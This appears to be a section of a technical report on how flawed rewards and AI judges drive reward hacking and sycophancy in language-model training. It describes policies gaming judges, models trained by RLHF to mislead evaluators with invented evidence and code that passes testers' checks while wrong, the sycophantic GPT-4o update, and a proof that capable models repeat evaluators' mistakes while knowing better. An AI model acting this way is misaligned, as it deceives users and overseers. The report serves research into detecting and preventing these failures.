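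The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out problems, and the policy started slightly below that. Training on the judge's votes raised the policy's accuracy to a peak of 72.6%, so a policy can become more accurate than the judge used to train it. After the peak, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with correctness. The same policy reached 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for matching the answer key. A developer without a key would see only the rising reward and would not know when to stop training.

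Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and gave a reward of 1 to the one it chose and 0 to the other. Reward and accuracy diverged faster than with single scores, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. This happened even though seeing a correct solution next to a wrong one could expose the error. The experiment was preliminary, but both methods used the same total number of judgements, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

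They also found that gains in the judge's reward carried over to new problems more fully than gains in the answer-key reward did. They attribute this to judges making similar errors on many questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If so, a policy can learn to predict a judge's errors from relatively few examples and apply what it learns to many other questions.

Using a judge larger than the policy does not necessarily avoid the problem. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school maths problems. The judge read each problem and solution and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The relative probabilities it gave the two words determined the reward. In 11 of the 12 pairings of judge and policy, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The table shows some results on 200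 held-out problems after 150 training steps.

| Source of the reward | Size of the policy (parameters) | Accuracy before and after | Share of answers the judge accepts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
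| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Answer key | 0.5 billion | 33% → 32% | – |
| Answer key | 1.5 billion | 61% → 65% | – |

Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing. For the larger policy, the judge's reward limited the gain, because rewards based on the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points in a larger test of 500 problems. For the smaller policy, rewards based on the answer key produced no detectable gain either, so only the falls in accuracy are evidence against the judges. Judges that were better at distinguishing right from wrong answers before training generally accepted fewer wrong answers after it.

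Wang used no KL penalty, and the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so developers who use stronger judges and a penalty may see slower or smaller effects. But Kenton and colleagues' judge reasoned before voting, and its reward still diverged from accuracy.

### A judge that is a copy of the policy

If a copy of the policy judges bare answers by the policy's own beliefs, it is in the same position as human raters who have the same information as the policy. The honest answer then gets the highest reward, so the reward passes the test.

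But the copy adds no information about the world. Suppose the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on each of a set of yes-or-no questions. If its probabilities are accurate and it samples answers in proportion to them, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Training on the copy's verdicts makes it always answer "yes", which raises its accuracy only to 60%. On the other 40% of questions, the copy makes the same error as the policy and rewards it.

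Wang observed a gain of this kind with a judge that was not a copy. After 50 training steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's randomly sampled answers were 23 points more accurate. Without random sampling, its accuracy changed by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. The policy had mostly learned to give its usual answer more consistently.

The favourable result for bare answers may not extend to answers that include an explanation, because the judge's verdict can then depend on the explanation too. The judge's verdicts are easiest for the policy to predict when the judge is a copy of it, since both start with the same weights. Friedl and colleagues showed that, with a single evaluator, predictable mistakes break the incentive to be honest.

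In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer grade-school maths problems with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, then judge its own answers without the answer key. Zhou then used direct preference optimization to train the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

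Before training, the judge accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so t − f was 0.31. Because four answers in five were wrong, most of the answers it accepted were wrong. After training, in the run that Zhou analysed in detail, it accepted 91% of wrong answers, and t − f had fallen to 0.06. When Zhou chose the preferred answers with the answer key instead of the judge, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not grow.

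*RLSR* (2025) reports that another self-judging model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept getting better at integration problems when trained on its own verdicts. As a judge, it accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, so t − f was about 0.8. This is a much stronger signal than in Zhou's experiment, although the share of wrong answers accepted rose slowly during training in both experiments.

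The policy's accuracy also limits the damage. Zhou writes the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the accuracy A as

(1 − A) · f − A · (1 − t),

which can never exceed 1 − A, the share of answers that are wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-4B was right 89% of the time, and training on its own verdicts did not inflate its acceptance rate. The effect is not inevitable at lower accuracy either. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge on the maths problems, three of five runs showed it and two did not.

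A further test by Zhou casts doubt on the assumption that a copy of the policy judges by the policy's beliefs. Qwen3-4B got 93% of the same problems right when asked to solve them with reasoning. Yet when it judged finished answers, it accepted 72% of the wrong ones despite an instruction to recompute the result. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%.

Answering the question first gives the judge something close to a reference answer, if it can solve the problem. In a separate test on code, answering first made the smallest judge worse because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that the judge can match exactly, such as a number or a name.

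### Why many queries are not many raters

Kenton and colleagues' eight votes per answer reduce random variation in the judge's verdict, but they do not remove a mistake that the judge tends to make every time. In the earlier example, raters are right 95% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the misleading fifth. If a single AI judge has these accuracies, one query gives the right verdict on 80% of all questions, and a majority of nine queries gives it on 80.4%. Nine independent raters who were each right 80% of the time on every question would reach 98% by majority vote.

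On the misleading questions, a majority vote strengthens the incentive to give the false answer. The judge picks it 80% of the time on a single query, but the majority of nine queries favors it 98% of the time. If the developer averages the votes instead, the false answer's mean reward is still 0.8, with less noise.

A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

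effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both votes are always wrong on the same questions. In the example φ is 0.56, so nine queries are worth 1.6 votes, and no number of queries is worth more than 1.8.

Using different models as judges helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000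 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one.

These items are ambiguous by design, and the human majority is a weaker standard than an answer key. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0, on a task where models choose the better of two answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different, cheaper kind of automated judge. The language models also made nearly all of the errors that one of these cheaper judges had made with high confidence.

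A more accurate AI judge may not be more independent of the model it rates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between models that are individually accurate, and between models from the same developer. A company that uses one of its own models to judge another therefore faces some of the same problems as if a copy of the model were the judge, even if the two models differ in size.

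In Zhou's maths experiment, the wrong answers also passed judges that were not used in training. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three did, passed 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. When Zhou used such a panel as the reward, the share rose from 41% to 73%.

### Preference for a model's own output

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng) defines self-preference as a model scoring its own text above others' text that human annotators consider equally good. During training, a judge's general preference for the policy's style often cancels out, because all the candidate answers come from the policy and receive the same bonus. The preference has more effect when the baseline is an answer from a person or another model. Self-preference also matters if the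 judge favours the answer it would have given, because that answer may be false.

Self-preference bias is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own answer may simply be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore looks at questions the judge answered badly, and compares how often it picks its own bad answer with how often it picks another model's bad answer. Across 16 models and nine datasets, the judge's uncertainty on hard questions explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. Half of the results lost statistical significance, but some bias remained.

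*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for quality by having several models rank the same medical answers and comparing each judge's ranking of its own answer with the outside judges' ranking of it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Removing the grading rubric did not weaken the effect, and revealing who had written each answer changed it by only about 8%, so hiding authorship would do little to reduce it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that models preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones when the content was of similar quality.

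More capable models seem to show self-preference bias too. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes increased it. Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, reports that stronger models are better judges overall but overestimate their own accuracy, and that their judging suffers more when their own answer is wrong.

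AI judges may reward confidence as well as marking down doubt. Kenton and colleagues observed that authoritative language was associated with high rewards for wrong answers, even though the judge was told to ignore persuasive language.

### What AI judges can check

Most of these experiments used judges that only read and reasoned. AI judges can also run code, search the web and open the sources an answer cites, and they can do this for far more answers than human raters could. This changes the information available to the judge, which matters more for the incentive than whether the judge is a person or a model.

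Zhou had models judge programs by reading them, and used hidden tests to find out which programs worked. A small Qwen3 model accepted 45% of its own wrong programs, and a model almost five times its size accepted 26% of them. When the small model chose the best of 16 candidates for each problem, its choices passed the tests 29% of the time, hardly more than the 27% for a single candidate. A judge that ran suitable tests would have rejected the programs that failed them, however convincing they looked.

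Reasoning before the verdict may help an AI judge even without tools. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies on open-ended tasks and used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, to score the results. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges learned to raise their scores from those judges at the expense of their scores from gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. But gpt-oss-120b is itself an AI judge, and Wang notes that part of the improvement came from outputs that exploited such judges.

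When a judge finds a reliable source on a factual question, it nearly has the correct answer, so the honest answer gets the highest reward. If the sources it finds share an error, the policy may be able to predict that error and get more reward by repeating it. Search therefore helps most on questions where the available sources are accurate and the judge would otherwise rely on its memory.

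## Checking a trained reward model

A developer may not know what raters believed when they made their choices. But if those choices were used to train a reward model, the developer can measure which answers it scores higher. Questions on which the user holds a false belief are especially useful, because the developer can compare the score of a truthful answer with that of an answer that agrees with the user. Researchers call this kind of agreement sycophancy.

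The check has five steps.

1. Choose questions with known answers, including many that raters tend to get wrong.
2. Write three versions of each question: one neutral, one in which the user suggests a false answer, and one in which the user suggests the correct answer.
3. Generate many correct and many incorrect answers to each version, matched in length, tone and format.
4. Score all the answers with the reward model.
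5. Within each question, compare the average scores of the correct and incorrect answers, and then compare their highest scores.

The neutral version of a question, which contains no suggested answer, shows whether a reward model would rank the answers wrongly even without the user's influence. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions whose answers a reward model ranked correctly in this version. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, their five reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases.

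The version with a correct suggestion shows whether the added words alone make the ranking worse. The oldest of the five models favoured the right answer only 60% of the time even when the user suggested it, so its failures are probably not all due to a preference for agreeing with the user. The Allen Institute's model favoured correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58% of the time, which looks much more like that preference.

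The questions that raters get wrong matter most because an average can hide them. Raters can be right on most questions and still reward a policy for giving false answers to the ones it can detect as misleading. A developer should therefore report results on those questions separately.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user phrases their view as a question instead of an assertion. It also points out that each existing benchmark fixes the number of turns, the content of the user's objection and whether the user names an answer. A developer can compare two reward models with one wording, but needs several wordings to learn how one model behaves in general.

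### Matching the answers

If the correct answers are longer than the incorrect ones, the check partly measures how length affects the reward model's scores. Fein and colleagues lengthened correct answers to maths problems from about 170 words to about 480. The oldest reward model then scored them above wrong answers more often, while several newer ones did so less often. A difference in length can therefore make a reward model look better or worse than it is.

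Formatting can have a larger effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that preference models favoured answers rewritten as lists 89.5% of the time. Confidence also needs to be matched, because reward models often give hedged answers lower scores.

A language model asked to change only whether an answer agrees with the user may also correct typos or tidy the layout. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. To apply the method here, a developer would take an answer that corrects the user, have the model rewrite it to agree, and then have the model rewrite the result to correct the user again. The developer would compare the two rewrites and discard the original. Because both have been through the rewriter, any general polish it adds should cancel out.

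Reber and colleagues prove that this works if the rewrite's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of everything else. The first condition may fail for factual answers, because defending a false claim often requires inventing evidence, while a correction can use real evidence. Developers should therefore still compare the length and tone of the finished answers.

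### Why the highest scores matter

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when optimization makes agreement more common. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p and otherwise corrects it. Let M_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and M_correct the same average over its correcting answers. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so adding up the new probabilities in each group gives

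odds of agreement after training = p/(1 − p) · M_agree/M_correct.

Agreement becomes more common exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. Their general result covers any measurable feature g of an answer:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to have higher values of exp(r/β).

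When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so comparing the two averages amounts to comparing mean scores. As β falls, the highest scores count for more. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the mean score favours agreement, but strong optimization favours correction because a few rare corrections score very high. Rare, very high-scoring agreement can likewise outweigh a mean that favours correction.

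Suppose every answer that corrects a user's mistake scores 1.0. Of the answers that agree with the user, 90% score 0 and the other 10% are fluent defences of the mistake that score 2.5. Corrections average 1.0 and agreeing answers average 0.25, so the reward model seems to reward truthful answers more. If the starting model agrees with the user 20% of the time, training has the following effect.

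| KL penalty weight β | M_agree / M_correct | How often the trained optimum agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 40 | 91% |
| 0.1 | about 330,000 | almost 100% |

Training makes the false answer more common when the weight is below about 0.74. Starting with a model that rarely agrees with the user gives only limited protection. A model that agreed 1% of the time would agree 29% of the time after training at a weight of 0.25.

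Choosing the best of N candidates depends only on how the scores rank. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. Shapira and colleagues show that, leaving ties aside,

change in the average of g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 candidates makes an answer at the 99th percentile about 14 times as likely, and one at the median about 2,000 times less likely. In the example, the system returns an agreeing answer 8% of the time with four candidates, 28% with sixteen and 73% with sixty-four. A developer who tested only with four candidates would conclude that selection reduces agreement.

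The check should therefore compute M_agree/M_correct at the penalty weight planned for training and show which answers rank highest. The sample must also be large enough to include rare answers. A sample of 64 agreeing answers will almost certainly include a kind that makes up 10% of all agreeing answers, but has a 53% chance of missing a kind that makes up 1%.

### How often reward models favour agreement

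Shapira and colleagues measured the mean gap on prompts from SycophancyEval, a test set that accompanied Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In some prompts, the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user rejects the model's previous answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the answers.

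Agreeing answers had a higher mean score than correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so a larger model did not solve the problem.

The figure is rough. The two instructions may have produced answers that differed in tone as well as content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. They also counted every positive gap, however small. With 64 answers of each kind, a gap below about a third of the standard deviation of the scores is hard to distinguish from zero. At least one prompt had no factual answer, since the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

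A second test checked whether the sign of the gap predicts how optimization changes agreement. Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by sign, drew N new answers to each prompt from a different language model, and returned the one the reward model scored highest. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative gap. Some match was to be expected because the same reward model had measured the gap and chosen the winners, but the result shows that the sign also predicted the direction of change for answers from another model.

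Sharma and colleagues' work gives a better idea of the upper tail. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared detailed corrections with answers that convincingly agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 usually scored the correction higher, but for the misconceptions that Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true, it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Against brief corrections with no explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time, so the result depends heavily on how closely the two answers match in detail.

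The agreeing answers had an advantage because each was the best of 4,096 samples according to a similar reward model. This makes the comparison an unfair measure of the average answer, but more relevant to what a policy might learn under strong optimization. A related test used the Claude 2 reward model to score 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the highest-scoring answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. No truthful answer was available about 25% of the time, so even a selector that always preferred truthful answers would have returned a sycophantic one in those cases. For about half of these misconceptions, a false answer therefore scored highest even though the candidates included a truthful one.

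### Tracing the gap to raters' choices

A gap in the scores may come from the raters or from errors in fitting the reward model. Shapira and colleagues link it to the raters with a statistic B. Take every pair of one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, weighted by how often the starting model produces them. For each pair, calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. B is the average:

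B = average of log(P(agreeing beats correcting) / P(correcting beats agreeing)).

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the fit is exact, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two answers' scores. Averaging over pairs then gives the mean score of agreeing answers minus the mean score of correcting answers. This reward gap is therefore positive exactly when B is positive.

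B can be negative even if raters choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but B is −0.02 because the log-odds scale gives more weight to win rates near 0% or 100%.

When preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the sign of B can mislead. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove a lower limit. Let ε be the average error in the fitted probabilities for these pairs, and let all the actual and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The reward gap is then at least

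B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 3 percentage points, the reward is guaranteed to favour agreement when B is above 0.33. A B of 0.33 corresponds to raters preferring agreement about 58% of the time on every pair.

A developer who has both the comparisons and the reward model can use B to decide what to fix. If B is clearly positive, more comparisons from the same raters will reproduce the problem. If B is clearly negative but the reward model still scores agreement higher, the problem is more likely in how the model was fitted to the comparisons.

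#### What human comparisons favour

Sharma and colleagues provided early evidence that human raters favour answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers, and had GPT-4 describe how each pair differed on 23 features. A logistic regression on these features predicted the raters' choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, other things being equal.

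That analysis didn't separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates them in three datasets, using a language model to grade both the user's claims and the answers. The datasets are HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. The second column below gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The third is calculated from the paper's counts and covers only comparisons in which exactly one answer agreed when it should not have.

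| Dataset | Lead of more agreeable answers | How often raters chose the answer that wrongly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.6 points | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 points | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 points | 50% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery. But if truthful answers received higher rewards, the figures in the last column should be well below 50%, and none of them is. The answers differed in other ways too, so raters may have had good reasons for some of these choices.

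Results for false claims vary. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, more agreeable answers led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Among American raters in Community Alignment, more agreeable answers led by 10.1 points on false factual claims and 3.4 on true ones. The 10.1-point figure is uncertain because it comes from only 375 comparisons, drawn from 125 choices among four answers.

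Shapira and colleagues suggest that the tilt is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception. The high figure for moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this idea, but the overall lead is larger in HH-RLHF. Nobody has yet tested the idea by having prompt writers and independent raters judge the same answers.

Results for AI judges differ when the answers are matched. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to 100 opinionated questions to be more sycophantic. People and reward models each chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The rewrites added flattery and agreement on matters of opinion, so the result may not apply to factual errors.

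### What a pass does not show

A reward model that favours the correct answers in the test can still score other incorrect answers above correct ones, and training can lead the policy to produce those incorrect answers. A developer can reduce this risk by repeating the check with answers from later versions of the policy, especially the highest-scoring ones.

The check also needs questions with known answers, and the reward model may be most reliable on these. Its training data may even contain the answers to public benchmarks. On unsettled questions, it may score an answer mostly by how it sounds and whether it fits what people already believe. New or obscure questions with verified answers make a better test, but they still can't show how the model will score answers that nobody can check.

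A pass doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be free of sycophancy, either. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at successive stages of training and found that much of their sycophancy was present before preference training began. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) shows in theory that sycophancy can arise without any reward for agreement. If users are more likely to check surprising answers, a model that benefits from looking reliable can avoid scrutiny by giving answers close to what users already think.

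### A penalty for agreement

If the check finds that the reward favours agreement, the developer can subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt:

λ = max(0, β · log(M_agree / M_correct)).

Subtracting λ from the agreeing answers' scores divides M_agree by exp(λ/β). This choice of λ lowers M_agree to the level of M_correct, so the odds of agreement stay where they started. If M_agree is already smaller, the penalty is zero. The resulting policy provably has the smallest KL divergence from the one that training would otherwise have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model.

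In the invented example, a penalty of 0.92 at a weight of 0.25 brings agreement down from 91% to the original 20%, but it does not change how the agreeing answers rank against each other. The fluent defence of the mistake made up a tenth of those answers before training and makes up nearly all of them afterwards, so the policy misleads users as often as before, but more persuasively.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps agreement from rising on average, though agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Both versions require the developer to know which beliefs are false and to have a detector that recognises agreement even when an answer only implies it. The policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors, just as it can exploit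 the reward model's.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy when choosing the best of N answers. Fein and colleagues instead removed a direction associated with agreement from the reward model's activations. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

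## What training on a failing reward does to a model

Whether a model learns to give the false answers that its reward scores above true ones depends on the training as well as the reward. The policy has to produce those answers often enough for training to reinforce them, and the run has to be long enough and the KL penalty weak enough for the policy to change. What the model learns from the training questions must also carry over to the questions people ask it later.

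### From a higher reward to a more frequent answer

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that the policy produces. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of repeating a certain misconception, and training samples 32 answers to the question. The misconception has about a 0.3% chance of appearing at all, so its high reward will almost certainly have no effect. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that a reward function never evaluates the motivations that a model doesn't try out.

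However, training a model on one question also affects its answers to others. If the same kind of mistake is possible on 10,000 training questions, a policy with this error rate will make it about 32 times. Reinforcing those few answers can make the mistake more common across all 10,000 questions.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, borrows an equation from population genetics to predict how behaviours spread. It uses two measurements from before reinforcement learning: how common the behaviour is, and its reward advantage g over the alternatives, in standard deviations of the rewards within a group of answers. In the basic form of such an equation, the log-odds L of the behaviour change with each batch by

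dL/dt = c · g,

where c is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If g stays the same, a behaviour that starts at 1% has log-odds of −4.6 and needs 4.6/(c · g) batches to reach 50%. A behaviour that starts at 0.01% has log-odds of −9.2. It is a hundred times rarer but needs only twice as long, provided that the policy samples it at all.

A companion equation predicts that the reward rises in proportion to the remaining spread among the rewards. With the constant fitted on a single run, its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 training runs. Those gains came from many parts of the reward, so the correlation supports the general method more than it supports any forecast about false answers.

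The KL penalty determines where the odds stop moving, and a longer run brings them closer to that point. In the earlier yes-or-no example with a penalty weight of 0.1, the fully trained policy says "yes" 0.2% of the time. If training stopped after a quarter of the shift in log-odds, the policy would still say "yes" 52% of the time. A developer who stops early may therefore see little harm from a reward that would cause a lot in a longer run.

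The model's behaviour on new questions is harder to predict. A policy that earns reward by repeating a misconception might learn only that answer, a confident style, or how to predict what raters believe. Any of these can raise the reward during training. On a subject that training never covered, a memorised misconception has no effect, but a policy that has learned to predict raters' beliefs will give new false answers wherever it predicts that raters are wrong.

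### Higher approval without higher accuracy

An early experiment with human evaluators found that ordinary RLHF could make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, while the other wrote programs. Evaluators judged 250 tasks of each kind without knowing whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The 35 experienced readers who judged the answers had three minutes per question. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

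| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to ratings of single answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

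Correctness barely improved under any of these rewards. The evaluators in the second row were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result.

Only the reward in the first row came from pairwise comparisons. For programs, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests available and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people.

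After training, the coding model's wrong programs could pass not only those two tests but also all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote later. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full test set but failed the evaluator's first test. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator tried. The trained model's code also had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, so evaluators relied more on testing it and less on reading it. On the passage questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

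Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. On a subset of 160 tasks, correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted increased much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the harm. On the questions, though, weaker arguments may explain part of the difference. The true reward depended only on the model's choice of answer, so evaluators often found its explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure, which the study counted as disagreement.

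The experiment with passages has two other weaknesses. A passage of about 5,000 tokens takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues' summary of their training data also lists only the question and the two options as the model's input. If that list is complete, the model never saw the passage and would have had little chance of learning which answer was right, so a more persuasive argument would have been the easiest way to get more reward. The programming model received the full problem, so this second criticism doesn't apply to it.

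Later experiments with AI judges, such as Zhou's on grade-school maths, also raised approval without raising accuracy. But models exploit some flawed rewards more readily than others. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four games with hidden loopholes and found that the models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, on which reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers had expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one coding problem to another. In their fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. The same reward may therefore do more damage to some models than to others.

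### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

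OpenAI's automated evaluations and its trials with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release. The user trials were poorly suited to finding this problem because they measured approval from the same kind of people as the new reward did.

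A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two, but like a pairwise preference, it depends on what the user likes and knows. The episode is weaker evidence about the cause than Wen and colleagues' experiment, because several things changed at once and OpenAI does not report a test in which it added only the thumbs ratings. Much of the bad behaviour also concerned users' feelings and plans, where there may be no factual answer to get wrong.

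### What an ideal learner would do

Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about a model that learns as well as possible. Their evaluator decides which answer it thinks is correct, and the model receives 1 if its answer matches and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, given what the model observes, the evaluator's most probable answer to some training question differs from the answer most likely to be true. A model is *robustly capable* if it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under every possible change to its environment, including changes that did not occur in training. For example, a weather model would have to adjust its answers correctly after learning that the wind gauge had jammed.

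According to the first theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable model reproduces the evaluator's verdicts and is therefore dishonest. The proof has two steps. First, the model is rewarded only for matching the evaluator, so its best answer is the evaluator's most probable verdict. Second, an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt shows that a model that adapts perfectly to every change must have an accurate picture of its environment, so it has a better guess about the truth but doesn't report it.

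Friedl and colleagues call a model honest only if all its answers are honest, so a single learnable mistake by the evaluator is enough to make the model dishonest. The same model still tells the truth on questions where the evaluator is predictably right.

The proof assumes that the model is optimal under every change, which is true of no real model. The false answer follows from a weaker assumption, that the model is optimal on the training questions. The stronger assumption establishes that the model has a better answer than the one it gives. A less capable model might repeat the raters' misconception because it has no better guess. Users would receive the same false answer from either model, but only the more capable one would have hidden knowledge that a developer could try to bring out.

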